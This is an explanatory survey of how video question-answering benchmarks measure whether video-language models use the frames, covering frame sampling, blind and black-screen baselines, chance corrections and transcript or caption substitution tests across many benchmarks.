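# Measuring whether video-understanding models watched the videos they describe

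## How a model receives a video, and what counts as having watched it

A video-language model is an AI system that takes in text and frames from a video, sometimes with the sound or a transcript, and answers in text. Developers use such models to search recordings, summarize lectures and pick out events in footage. Researchers rank them mostly by video question answering, in which the model receives a video and a question about it, then either picks one of several options or writes its own answer. A benchmark is a collection of such questions with their videos, and a model's accuracy is the share of questions it gets right. High accuracy sometimes reflects something other than understanding of the videos, though it is usually treated as evidence of understanding.

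*Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from a large set of training questions, which asks what a person relies on for support while going down a cliff. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini correctly answered that it was a rope, although it had received only text and no video. People who go down cliffs mostly use ropes, so the question can be answered without the video. A benchmark would give that answer the same credit as one from a model that had found the rope in the video. The paper reports that leading models can answer roughly 40 to 60% of the questions in popular video benchmarks from text alone.

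Image question answering had the same problem. In 2017, Goyal and colleagues showed that models at the time relied more on the text than on the image. To address this, they built a dataset that paired each question with two similar images that had different answers. Video seemed less vulnerable, because a question about events spread over many frames should be harder to guess.

### From video file to tokens

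A model almost never receives a whole video. Ten minutes of footage at 30 frames per second contain 18,000 frames, and software selects a few dozen or a few hundred of them to pass to the model. One common rule is to select a fixed number of frames, often 16, 32 or 64. *HanDyVQA* (2025), a benchmark about hands manipulating objects, divides a video of L frames into n equal segments and takes the frame at the center of each, so frame k (counting from zero) is at position k·L/n + L/(2n), rounded down. Another rule is to select frames at a fixed rate, most often one per second. A long video would then require more computation than is available, so *Frame Sampling Strategies Matter* (2025) combines the fixed rate with a maximum number of frames, and with a minimum for very short clips.

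Evaluators differ over how to sample a video that exceeds the frame limit. *Meta-Video* (2026), a proposal for standardized evaluation, switches to frames spaced evenly across the whole video. The alternative is to keep sampling once a second and stop at the limit. On 100 videos from the long portion of Video-MME, a widely used benchmark, 32 frames spread over the whole video gave a score of 49.3%, and 32 frames from the opening gave 47.3%. *Meta-Video* treats the two-point difference as a reason to spread the frames out, but it seems more interesting that the difference is so small. With three questions per video, it amounts to six questions, even though the videos run for half an hour or more and the clipped version covers only the first 32 seconds. Random choice would score 25%, so either the openings of these videos are very informative or much of the score comes from something other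 than the frames.

The selected frames then pass through an encoder and a connector before they reach the language model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) writes this as z = P(E(x)), where x is the sequence of frames. The encoder, E, is a neural network that turns frames or short clips into numerical features. The connector, P, converts those features into vectors of the kind a language model uses for words. Each vector in z is a token, and the language model processes these tokens in one sequence with the tokens of the question.

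The number of tokens a model can process limits how much of a video it can receive. According to *Video understanding*, Google's guide for developers who use its Gemini models, each frame takes 258 tokens, or 66 at low resolution, and each second of sound takes another 32. An hour of video with sound, at one frame per second and the higher resolution, therefore takes slightly over a million tokens, about the most that a model with a million-token context can hold. Evaluators often use far fewer frames. For most of the benchmark scores in *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5*, Google sampled one frame per second and then thinned the result to at most 256 frames, which leaves one frame every 14 seconds for an hour-long video.

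Some leading models do not accept video files. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists text and images as that model's only inputs, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same two for all current Claude models. Testers therefore have to choose frames from the video and send them as images, so the score depends partly on their choices. In *Video-MME-v2* (2026), the successor to Video-MME, Gemini-3-Pro received one frame per second, GPT-5 received 50 frames in total, and most open models received 64 or 512. The number of frames can change the score considerably, but more frames do not always improve it. With no sound or subtitles, the largest Qwen3.5 model in its reasoning mode rose from 39.3% to 48.8% when it received 512 frames instead of 64, while a smaller model of the same family fell from 32.6% to 28.5%.

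Along with the frames, a model may receive the soundtrack, a transcript or subtitles, the title, and the description. Gemini-3-Pro answered 66.1% of the questions in *Video-MME-v2* correctly with the sound and 56.8% without it. Google says it converts "metadata" to tokens but does not specify what the metadata contain, so an outside tester who submits a YouTube link cannot assume that the model receives only pictures and sound, without the title. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a mode, available in some Gemini models since September 2026, in which the model selects which stretches of frames, sound or transcript to load. A model in that mode may answer from the transcript and never load a frame.

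### What falls between the frames

Sampling once a second can miss anything that lasts less than a second. Google warns developers that fast action may lose detail at this rate, and Doshi and Lučić say a model easily misses split-second changes and tight cuts.

A fixed number of frames covers long videos less well, because the gaps between frames grow with the video's length. The average video in *Video-MME-v2* lasts 10.4 minutes, so 64 evenly spaced frames are almost ten seconds apart. An event that lasts d seconds, begins at a random moment, and is shorter than the gap g has a d/g chance of appearing in a frame. For a two-second event in such a video, that is about one in five. Even a frame that catches the event may not show what happened, since a still of a hand on a door handle looks much the same whether the door is opening or closing. *From Captions to Keyframes* (2025) notes that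 even spacing also often skips moments of action and returns near-copies of static scenes.

More information is lost when frames are converted to tokens. Wu and colleagues point out that strong compression can remove brief events, small objects and relations between distant moments. In *Video-Index*, an audit of 115 video benchmarks, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this loss from the loss caused by skipping frames. They gave a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, either sharper frames or more of them. Sharper frames helped more on 11 benchmarks, more frames helped more on three, and the difference was small on the rest. On long videos, however, extra frames often helped. Of 30 benchmarks whose videos average at least five minutes, Gemini 3.5 Flash gained five points or more on 18 when it was allowed more frames, and on nine it was still improving at 600 frames. On the remaining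 12, the extra frames may have contained nothing needed to answer the questions, or the model may have been poor at using so many.

Models get some questions wrong because the decisive moment fell between two of the frames they received. A correct answer in that case is suspect, because the model got it from another source.

### Where an answer can come from

The wording of the question is one such source. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a question that asks how a cookie changes after someone decorates it, with "more colorful" as one of the options. The word "decorated" strongly suggests that answer. The options can also be enough if a model can rule out the unlikely ones. When a question asks where a cook is pouring oil and offers the sink, the floor, the counter and the wok, only the wok fits with cooking. General knowledge is another source, and it supplies the rope in the cliff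 example. Researchers use the term language prior for the answer a model expects from wording and general knowledge, before any visual evidence.

A model may also have been trained on the benchmark or its videos. *Video-MME-v2* tries to prevent this by excluding classic films and famous channels and by choosing recent material, with over 80% of its videos published in 2025 or later and nearly 40% after October 2025. This protection weakens as new models are trained on more recent data. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026, which is later than most or all of those videos. Song and colleagues add that a model can also draw on other questions in the same benchmark, because when many questions are near-copies, the answer to one suggests the answer to the next.

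A model can also receive the video's title, description and transcript. Using only a lecture's transcript, it can answer most questions about what the lecturer argued.

Video frames can contribute different amounts of information. A single frame can show that a scene is set in a kitchen. Several frames in any order can show that the cook used both a knife and a wok. Showing which came first requires frames in their proper order, unless a model can infer it from general knowledge, since people usually chop before they fry. Song and colleagues' series of tests gives a model increasing access: the answer options only, then the question as well, then other items from the benchmark, then one frame or a written caption, and finally shuffled frames or a short piece of the video.

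A shortcut is any way of reaching the right answer without using the ability a question is meant to test. Whether a source is a shortcut depends on the question. For example, reading the transcript is a shortcut when the question tests whether a model can recognize a gesture, but not when it asks what a speaker said.

### What "watched" means

Under a workable counterfactual definition, a model watched a video, for the purposes of one answer, if changing the visual content that determines the correct answer would change the model's answer. For example, if a model is asked what a climber is using and the video shows a rope, a model that watched should answer "a ladder" if the rope is replaced with a fixed ladder, but still answer "a rope" if only the climber's helmet is repainted.

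This modest standard applies to one answer at a time, so a model may watch for one question about a video and not for the next. A model can also meet it and still answer wrongly, for example by mistaking a blurred chain for a rope. Watching also comes in degrees. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026), an audit of questions about traffic videos, measures how much the video raises the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer to each question. If that probability rises from 0.90 without the video to 0.99 with it, the video contributed something, though not much. Wu and colleagues rank the evidence for video comprehension on four levels, and put answers that depend on the video one level above answers that are merely correct.

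Three claims about a model and a video are easy to confuse, and they need different evidence.

Whether a model can answer a question without the video depends on the question and on how much the model knows. An evaluator can test this by asking the question without providing the video. The rope question can be answered this way, and more questions will be answerable without their videos as models learn more about the world.

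The claim that a model did answer without using the video is about what happened on a particular occasion. A model that has the cliff video in front of it may have found the rope in one of the frames, even though it would have said "a rope" anyway. *Accuracy Without Grounding* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. It tests each question twice, once with the original video and once with a black screen, and subtracts the second result from the first:

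VDG(q) = correct(q, original) − correct(q, black screen)

The visual dependency gap is a model's accuracy with the original video minus its accuracy with a black screen. Each question scores +1 if the model is right only with the video, −1 if it is right only with the black screen, and 0 if it is right both times or wrong both times. The gap is the average of these scores. When the model is right both times, a tester can't tell from the score whether it used the frames when it had them. To find out, the tester has to alter the video so that the right answer changes, and check whether the model's answer changes with it.

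The claim that the model's account of what it saw is true is stronger still. A model might correctly answer "a rope", but its explanation might describe the climber leaning back on a red rope when the color is invented. Zhang and colleagues found a class of questions that models answered by inferring from the text what the video probably showed, such as a cat grooming itself, and the inference happened to match the real video. Conversely, a model may rely on the frames and still describe them wrongly. People who read a model's summary instead of watching the recording depend most on this claim, but a benchmark that checks only the chosen option does not test it.

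### Scoring, chance and the benchmarks that recur

Most video benchmarks are multiple choice, because a program can grade the answers by comparing the model's letter with the answer key. Chance accuracy is the share of questions that random guessing would get right on average, which is 1/K for questions with K options, or 25% with four options. Where the number of options varies, Song and colleagues compute chance question by question. Blind accuracy is the share a model gets right from the question and options without the video, and chance accuracy is its baseline. Full accuracy is the share the model gets right when it also receives the video as the benchmark specifies.

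Guessing inflates both figures. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share p of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is p + (1 − p)/4, so if it scores 60%, p is about 47%. With eight options, the same model would score about 53%. Raw percentages from benchmarks with different numbers of options are therefore not comparable, even if the model takes no shortcuts.

In open-ended scoring, the model writes its own answer, so it can't get clues from answer options, and there is no simple figure for chance. It can still guess an answer such as "a rope" from the question's wording and general knowledge, as easily as it could choose it from a list. Another language model usually judges whether the answer matches the reference, as in Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 on the EgoTempo benchmark, so the judge's mistakes affect the score.

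Seven benchmarks come up repeatedly in this literature. Most NExT-QA questions are about why things happen in everyday videos and in what order. EgoSchema uses first-person footage, MVBench gathers 20 tasks that involve change over time, and the Perception Test uses short scenes that participants acted out for it. Video-MME covers many subjects, with videos from 11 seconds to an hour long, and LVBench focuses on long recordings. Unlike the others, *Video-MME-v2* bases its main score on groups of four related questions. The last column of the table gives the time between frames when a model receives 64 of them.

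| Benchmark | Year | Typical video length | Format (chance accuracy) | Gap at 64 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 2021 | 44 seconds on average | 5 options (20%); also an open-ended version | 0.7 seconds |
| EgoSchema | 2023 | 3 minutes | 5 options (20%) | 3 seconds |
| Perception Test | 2023 | 23 seconds on average | 3 options (33%) | 0.4 seconds |
| MVBench | 2023 | mostly 5 to 35 seconds | mostly 3 or 4 options (about 27%) | 0.1 to 0.5 seconds |
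| Video-MME | 2024 | 17 minutes on average | 4 options (25%) | 16 seconds |
| LVBench | 2024 | 68 minutes on average | 4 options (25%) | 64 seconds |
| *Video-MME-v2* | 2026 | 10.4 minutes on average | 8 options (12.5%) | 10 seconds |

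## Asking the question without the video

The most direct way to find out whether a question needs its video is to ask it without the frames, sound or transcript. If a model's accuracy in this blind test is well above chance, the words alone give part of the answer. Some developers now run this test while designing a benchmark. *CapMem* (2026), which tests how well models remember first-person videos, includes a blind condition to catch answers that come from a model's training instead of the footage.

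### Four ways to take the video away

The simplest version of this test gives the model only text. Zhang and colleagues added an instruction to choose the most likely answer using knowledge and common sense. Song and colleagues also told the model that it would not see the video. If testers leave that out, they instead measure whether the model notices that the video is missing.

A second version of the test replaces the video with a black one of the same length. This keeps the usual input format, since a model trained on videos may behave differently when it receives no frames. As *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) points out, this separates the effect of removing the visual content from the effect of removing the video itself.

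A text-only language model is a stricter control, because it has no visual encoder and never trained on images or video. Zhang and colleagues tested four. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, answered 45.0% of the Video-MME questions correctly. Two older video models, Video-LLaVA and Chat-UniVi-V1.5, scored 39.9% and 40.6% on the same benchmark when given the video.

The last version uses no model. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, wrote five fixed rules for choosing an option. One picks the option that shares the most words and short phrases with the question. The others pick the longest option, the shortest, the one most similar to the rest, and the one least similar. They report the best result of the five for each benchmark, which is generous because nobody would know beforehand which rule to use. *EgoWitness* (2026), a benchmark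 of spatial memory in first-person video, instead uses a simple classifier trained on the words in the questions and options. When the testers permuted the options, the classifier's accuracy fell to 27.87%, close to uniform guessing.

A badly run blind test can make a benchmark look better than it is. Video-MME reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored less than 15% without the video, where random guessing would score 25%, and presents the low score as evidence that its questions require the video. Zhang and colleagues attribute the score to refusals, and when they told the model not to refuse, it scored 41.4%. Piercy and colleagues found a similar problem with QBench-Video, a benchmark about picture quality. Its own scoring program gave a blind run 17.3%, where chance is 37.3%, because it did not accept a letter in parentheses and 562 of the 868 answers had that form. A more lenient program gave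 the same run 50.8%. A score far below chance, as both of these were, is a warning sign, because a model that answers every question should rarely do much worse than random guessing.

### Blind accuracy on three popular benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues gave seven leading models the questions and options from three benchmarks. Besides Video-MME, they used VideoMMMU, which tests what a model can learn from professional and educational videos, and the multiple-choice part of MMVU, which asks college-level questions about specialist subjects.

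| Model | Video-MME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 38.6% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.2% | 37.9% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 41.0% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.7% | 44.3% | 55.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3% | 52.7% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

Without the video, every model scored at least 20 points above chance on every benchmark, and newer models in a family did better than older ones. Blind accuracy on VideoMMMU rose by more than eight points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the progress on these leaderboards therefore comes from models getting better at answering without the video. A developer also can't rely on filtering a benchmark once, because questions that the best blind model of 2024 got wrong may be easy for a model from 2026.

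The researchers sorted the questions that models answered without the video into four kinds. In the first, the wording gives the answer away. One Video-MME question offers several generic places, such as under a car or in a factory, and one oddly specific option that mentions a Spider-Man with four robotic arms, which is the correct answer. Questions of another kind require only outside knowledge, such as one that asks which item is not in a makeup bag and lists a sleep mask, a freckle pen, a sponge and lip balm. This kind was the most common in VideoMMMU and MMVU, which is unsurprising because both benchmarks cover academic subjects.

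A model can answer a third kind of question without the video by elimination. If the question is why someone hits a car with a hammer, the model can rule out the absurd purposes and choose the sensible one, which is to demonstrate how solid the car is.

In the fourth kind, the model imagines a plausible video and happens to be right. In the example, GPT-4o was asked why a man is angry and correctly answered that a woman had called him "moonpie". GPT-4o may have imagined this, but an answer that specific could also come from training data that describe the scene.

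Piercy and colleagues stress that a blind score above chance does not show why the model beat chance, a general difficulty that the moonpie case points to. General knowledge, clues in the options and earlier exposure to the benchmark would all raise the score.

### How many questions a model can really answer blind

The 40 to 60% of questions that Zhang and colleagues call answerable from text is raw blind accuracy, so it includes lucky guesses. The earlier correction for guessing removes them. With blind accuracy b and chance accuracy c, the share k of questions to which the model knows the answer is

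k = (b − c) / (1 − c)

For Gemini 3.1 Pro on Video-MME, k = (0.582 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 44%. None of the other six models has a k above 40% on that benchmark, and GPT-5-mini, at the other end of the table, falls from 45.2% to 27%. The correction is smaller when questions have more options. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 61.1% on VideoMMMU becomes 57%, and its 63.4% on MMVU becomes 54%.

The formula is crude because a model may be able to rule out some options without being able to identify the answer. If it could rule out two of the four options on every question and had to guess between the other two, it would score 50%, and the formula would give k = 33%, even though the model could not identify the answer to any question. The formula can also err in the other direction. If some questions have a tempting wrong option, a blind model will do worse than chance on them, which offsets some of its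 above-chance performance on the others.

A check in the same paper bears on the guessing problem. While selecting questions for training, Zhang and colleagues rotated the positions of the answer options and put the questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro again, still without any pictures. The results agreed 97% of the time. A model that picked at random could not be so consistent, and neither could one that simply favored the letter B. The check therefore shows that the model had a stable preference based on what the options said, at least for these training questions. (They did not run it on Video-MME.)

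A model that picks the same answer in every option order can still be right by luck. One LVBench question asks how many hostesses there are and offers 5, 1, 3 and 2. A model that always guesses three will choose it wherever it appears in the list, and will be right if the video shows three hostesses. Rotating the options can't distinguish this guess from knowledge of the video. To do that, a tester would need to ask the same question about different videos with different correct answers.

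The same uncertainty appears when a model is asked each question repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues put each training question to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, ten times without the video. On questions about videos, it was right all ten times for 7.1% and never right for 25.5%. It was right some of the time on the remaining two-thirds, so whether those count as answerable without the video depends on the threshold the tester chooses. Stronger models would presumably be right more consistently. Still, most of these results show that 40 to 60% of answers were correct without the video, not that models can answer 40 to 60% of the questions.

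### How much of the full score remains

Blind accuracy means more beside the accuracy of the same model with the video. Piercy and colleagues ran both conditions with Gemini 3.6 Flash on six benchmarks, using identical questions throughout. Their chance correction differs from the one above. It asks what part of the model's advantage over random choice remains once the video is gone:

share kept = (blind − chance) / (full − chance)

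On EgoSchema this is (47.6 − 20) / (80.6 − 20), or about 45%. On the Perception Test it is (37.8 − 31.6) / (82.6 − 31.6), or 12%.

| Benchmark | Chance | Best fixed rule | No video | Black video | Full | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 29.7% | 47.6% | 48.4% | 80.6% | 45% |
| QBench-Video | 37.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 53.5% | 74.7% | 32% |
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 23.0% | 40.3% | 42.5% | 86.7% | 30% |
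| LVBench | 25.0% | 29.2% | 40.4% | 37.6% | 84.1% | 26% |
| *Video-MME-v2* | 12.8% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 26.5% | 68.2% | 25% |
| Perception Test | 31.6% | 35.7% | 37.8% | 37.2% | 82.6% | 12% |

The blind model appears to keep 51% of its full accuracy on average, but this falls to 29% with the correction. The video supplies most of the advantage over chance on all six benchmarks, which is more encouraging than the raw percentages.

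Black videos gave nearly the same scores as no video. The largest difference, about four points, was on QBench-Video, possibly because it asks about brightness and exposure, so a black screen may itself suggest an answer. The black videos were silent, while the full condition on some of these benchmarks includes sound, so the pictures may not account for the whole difference between the black-video and full-condition scores.

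The fixed rules beat chance by three to ten points, roughly a third of the blind model's advantage over chance. The rest of that advantage requires some understanding of language or knowledge of the world. For one EgoSchema question about working with clay and a clay mold, only one of the five options mentions a mold. For another, about which two materials someone used to stir paint, only one option names two. A NExT-QA question about why a man moves his hand up and down a guitar has "strum guitar" among the choices. An LVBench question about which floor the Shibuya Sky observation deck is on can be answered from a Tokyo guidebook.

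These blind scores are fairly stable. Over five runs per benchmark, the standard deviation ranged from 0.16 to 1.20 points, well below even the Perception Test's 6.2-point margin over chance. When the testers provided only the video, without the question or options, and asked for a letter, accuracy fell to about chance or slightly below, so an uneven distribution of correct letters does not explain the blind scores.

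The share kept depends on how well the model uses the video, as well as on the questions. In Song and colleagues' audit, the scores for *Video-MME-v2* were 29.3% blind and 36.4% with 32 frames. Chance is 12.5%, so the share kept is about 70%, compared with 25% in the table. The two blind scores are close, so most of the difference comes from the full condition, in which Piercy and colleagues supplied one frame per second. A high share can mean that the questions are easy to guess, that the model received too few frames, or that it used them poorly.

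### Comparing models by how much the video helps

People mostly use benchmark scores to rank models, so it matters whether higher-ranked models make more use of the video. Jae Joong Lee's *Accuracy Without Grounding* measures this with the visual dependency gap, the accuracy a model loses when a black screen replaces the video. The gap ranged from −4.8 to 32.6 points across twenty models tested on 600 Video-MME questions.

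Models with nearly the same accuracy can have very different gaps. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 51.4% with the video and InternVL2-2B scored 51.3%, but their gaps were 10.7 and 21.8 points. Nemotron Nano 12B scored 44.0% with the video and 41.5% with a black screen, so the video hardly helped it. InternVL2-76B had the only negative gap. Lee ran it at reduced numerical precision to save memory, which may have damaged its image processing.

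Guessing affects the gap too. If a model knows a share v of the answers with the video and a share k without it, and guesses the rest at random, then

gap = (v − k)(1 − c)

With four options, the gap between accuracy with and without the video is three-quarters of the difference in the share of questions the model can answer without guessing. A 30-point gap on Video-MME thus corresponds to 40% of the questions. With eight options, it would correspond to about 34%, so gaps, like raw accuracy, are not directly comparable between formats.

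To test whether accuracy and use of the video can vary independently, Lee compared pairs of models on MVBench using McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. If the models were equally good, these questions should split about evenly between them. With the video, there were 86 such questions out of 462 for InternVL2-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and they split 58 to 28 in favor of InternVL2-8B. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by the total, (58 − 28)² / 86, or about 10.5. Equally good models would produce a split this uneven about once in a thousand trials. (The paper prints a smaller probability, 0.0003, but the conclusion is the same.) With black screens, the two models scored 47.6% and 46.0%, and the test found no reliable difference (p = 0.53).

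Lee infers that InternVL2-8B's lead over Qwen2-VL-7B comes from the video and not from better guessing. The pattern reversed on Video-MME, where the two models did not differ reliably with the video, but Qwen2-VL-7B did clearly better with black screens. Two models can therefore reach similar scores with different amounts of help from language priors.

This evidence is weaker than the contrast between the probabilities suggests. Failing to find a difference on black screens does not show that there is none, as the paper acknowledges. A more direct comparison is between the gaps themselves, which on MVBench were 26.6 points for InternVL2-8B and 20.8 for Qwen2-VL-7B, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. The Video-MME pattern held in only half of the resampled datasets, and no pair showed either pattern on EgoSchema. The wide range of gaps across the twenty models is better evidence that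 accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model relies on the video.

### Questions that are hard to guess

Blind accuracy can be close to chance. For *SuperMemory-VQA*, Alam, Siam and colleagues (2026) collected recordings from ten people wearing camera glasses and wrote questions that a wearer might later ask an assistant, such as where an object was or whether they skipped a planned cooking step. Each question has a correct option, a vague one, a wrong one and one that says the question is unanswerable. Without any recording, Qwen3-8B answered 23.8% of 1,017 questions correctly, slightly below the 25% expected from chance. Its accuracy ranged from 20.0% on questions about where objects were to 27.0% on questions about people's intentions. The best system with access to the recordings scored 61.0% on the full benchmark.

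The blind score is probably low partly because general knowledge helps little with questions about where a particular person left something. The test used only one small model and one participant's questions, and a stronger model might find clues that Qwen3-8B missed. But model size can't be the whole explanation, because the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 14 points above chance on Video-MME in Zhang and colleagues' blind test.

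The result also qualifies Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that video training data are so easy to guess because the questions carry the text patterns of the language models that wrote them. Language models drafted the *SuperMemory-VQA* questions too, although automated checks and human reviewers then revised them. Machine-written questions can evidently be hard to guess, at least for a small model.

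Removing the answer options also makes questions harder to answer without the video. *Moment-Video* (2026), which asks about very brief events, mixes multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Without the video, six models answered only 1.31 to 11.01% of the open-ended questions correctly, and they did better when they had options. The number of times something happened is hard to guess when nothing in the question narrows the range.

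A blind baseline can also show that a method contributes little. *Never Look Back* (2026) builds a memory of objects and their positions from first-person video and tests whether a model can answer questions from that memory alone. On questions about the motion of objects, one model scored 32.4% with no evidence, 33.4% with the memory, and 45.8% with 50 frames, so the memory added only one point. On questions about 3D perception, however, the memory raised accuracy from 23.6% to 40.1%.

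### Differences between kinds of question

A benchmark average can hide large differences between types of question. In *Accuracy Without Grounding*, the gap on Video-MME was about 40 points for questions about visible attributes, such as color, and close to zero for questions about temporal reasoning. On MVBench, LLaVA-Video-7B answered 86% of the scene-transition questions correctly with a black screen, but only 28% of those about changes of state. Lee attributes this to the scene-transition questions naming the thing they ask about. The contrast is much smaller for InternVL2-8B, at 66% and 54%, so it depends partly on the model.

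The sharpest differences come from *DementiaCare-Bench* (Sheikholeslami, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which has 2,023 questions about 94 clips from caregiver-training videos in which actors play people with dementia. The researchers tested twelve models with between 0 and 128 frames, and six scored highest with no frames. InternVL3-8B, for instance, scored 70.4% without frames and at most 65.9% with them. The two models with the lowest scores without frames gained the most from the video, which the researchers attribute to their weaker background knowledge.

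The open model Qwen3-VL-32B scored 83.6% overall without the video. It answered every clinical safety question correctly, and such a question might ask what a caregiver should do in principle. It scored 94% on questions about a person's appearance and other attributes, because the questions tended to name the attribute. It scored 50%, which is chance level, on whether the caregiver in the clip had responded appropriately.

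That last result is largely due to the benchmark's design. Thirty-eight of the source videos show the same incident twice, first with a common but unhelpful response and then with the one experts recommend. The question about appropriateness is worded identically for both clips, so a model that always answers "yes" gets one right and the other wrong. Rotating the options does not provide this control, which follows the same principle as the paired images Goyal and colleagues used in 2017.

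Sheikholeslami and colleagues also measured how often question writers misjudge what their questions require. They had designed 77.7% of the questions to need frames in order. They then gave each question to GPT-4o with no frames, one frame, shuffled frames and ordered frames. They ran each condition five times with the answer options reordered, and counted it as sufficient only if all five answers were correct. By this measure, 34.8% needed ordered frames and 49.8% needed no frames.

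Pure guessing would almost never produce five correct answers in five reordered trials of a four-option question. But the labels describe GPT-4o and do not carry over well to other models. In a held-out set of 297 questions, Qwen3-VL-32B, without any frames, still correctly answered 55.3% of those labeled as needing the ordered clip.

Training can change how a model behaves on such questions. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-32B on examples that included frames from unrelated clips, where the correct response was to say that the visual evidence was insufficient. Before training, the model scored 3.3 points worse with frames than without them, and afterward it scored 4.5 points better. However, the researchers report that about seven-eighths of this change came from questions that need no video. They interpret the change mainly as a reduction in overconfident guessing and claim little improvement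 in the model's ability to follow events.

### Answers that are right with and without the video

A blind test can't show how a model reached a right answer when it had the video. Lee found that models answered about 31% of Video-MME questions correctly only with the video, and about 30% correctly both with and without it. For the second group, the scores don't show whether the models used the frames.

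The group of questions a model answers correctly both with and without the video can't be small on a benchmark with high blind accuracy. In Piercy and colleagues' EgoSchema results, 47.6% of answers were right without the video and 80.6% with it. These figures add up to 128.2%, so the group must include at least 28.2% of the questions and could include as many as 47.6%.

Some evidence suggests that models do not simply fall back on the answer they would give without the video. In Lee's results, 6 to 7% of the questions were answered correctly only with the black screen. Piercy and colleagues give the example of a NExT-QA question about how a girl picks up food after it is cooked. Gemini 3.6 Flash correctly chose tongs without the video, but chose her hands when given the video. Some of these changes are random variation between runs, but the frames probably caused others. In those cases,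 the model was using the video even though it would have scored better without it.

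## Replacing the video with its title, transcript or captions

A blind test gives a model only the question and the answer options. A substitution test adds text derived from the video, such as its title or a transcript, and measures how much of the accuracy the model had with the video remains. Blind accuracy is the baseline, because any improvement over it should come from the added text.

The meaning of the result depends on where the text came from. Uploaders write titles and descriptions to present a video as a whole or to attract viewers, and may not mention the event that a question is about. A transcript contains only speech, so it leaves out actions and surroundings unless someone mentions them.

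Machine-written captions (descriptions of the picture, not subtitles) are a different kind of substitute, because another model has produced them from the frames. A model that answers correctly from captions did not need the video, but its answer may still have depended on visual content that a short description was enough to convey. A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, since the captioning model is usually not given the question and may have left out the detail that mattered.

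### Titles and descriptions

There is little evidence on titles alone. In one direct test, *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin et al., 2026) asked models to choose which of five orders matched a named character's outfit changes in an episode of a television series. Two models given only the show's name scored 17.8% and 19.4%, about the 20% expected from chance, so they are unlikely to have memorized the episodes. However, a show's name contains almost no information about a particular episode, while the title of a cooking video may name the dish that a question asks about.

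YouTube metadata can reveal a good deal about a video's general content. *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (2026) had four language models judge from metadata alone whether 1,047 videos were suitable for a dataset. The best model ranked a randomly chosen suitable video above an unsuitable one 82% of the time, and the weakest 73%, compared with 50% for random ranking. The median description was 121 words long, so the models had much more than a title to use. Judging whether a video fits a dataset is also easier than answering a question about one moment in it.

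A title can also mislead a model. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), a benchmark for detecting video misinformation, describes cases in which a model picked out a fragment of the title and built the rest of its analysis around it. To measure how often this happens, a tester would have to show a model the same video with a true title and with a false one. Few such experiments exist for titles supplied as metadata, although there are several for text that appears in the picture.

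### Transcripts and captions across 14 benchmarks

Researchers have tested transcripts and captions much more thoroughly. In *Video-Oasis*, Lim, Shim and colleagues (2026) audited 24,416 questions from 14 benchmarks using human review and six automatic tests, each with three models.

In three of the tests, the models received no pictures. One was an ordinary blind test. Another used a transcript of the soundtrack made by the speech recognition system Whisper. For the caption test, software divided each video into eight stretches, wrote one caption for each stretch from 16 of its frames, and joined the captions in order.

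The other three tests kept some of the video's frames but removed information about the order of events. In one, models received only the center frame, and in another they received up to 128 frames in random order. In the last, simpler models that match images to text compared single frames with each answer option and chose the best match.

The three models scored 34 to 36% in the blind test, 40 to 43% with the center frame, 43 to 45% with captions, 46 to 48% with transcripts and 51 to 52% with shuffled frames. The image-matching models scored 31 to 33%. Chance was about 25%. The transcript average is not directly comparable with the others because it covers only nine of the benchmarks, and within those only the questions whose videos had usable speech.

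Results for individual benchmarks are more informative, and the table gives them for one model, Qwen2.5-VL. LongVideoBench and MLVU use long videos, and MMR-V tests reasoning about what is implicit in a video.

| Benchmark | Chance | Blind | Transcript | Captions | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 29.1% | not tested | 65.9% | 62.4% |
| Video-MME | 25.0% | 38.2% | 64.0% | 52.4% | 65.3% |
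| MLVU | 16.7% | 27.3% | 52.1% | 42.7% | 53.6% |
| LongVideoBench | 21.3% | 42.1% | 54.3% | 48.4% | 59.7% |
| MVBench | 29.7% | 42.6% | 38.0% | 54.5% | 71.2% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 23.5% | not tested | 32.8% | 41.7% |
| MMR-V | 9.6% | 30.3% | 31.0% | 34.6% | 45.9% |
| All 14 | 25.6% | 33.5% | 46.8% (nine only) | 42.6% | 51.2% |

On Video-MME, the model did almost as well with only a transcript as with the frames, so a score of 65% is weak evidence of visual understanding if the model also had the speech. But the model may not have got the same questions right both times. Some questions may be answerable from speech and others from the frames, as Gemini-3-Pro's gain from sound on *Video-MME-v2* suggests.

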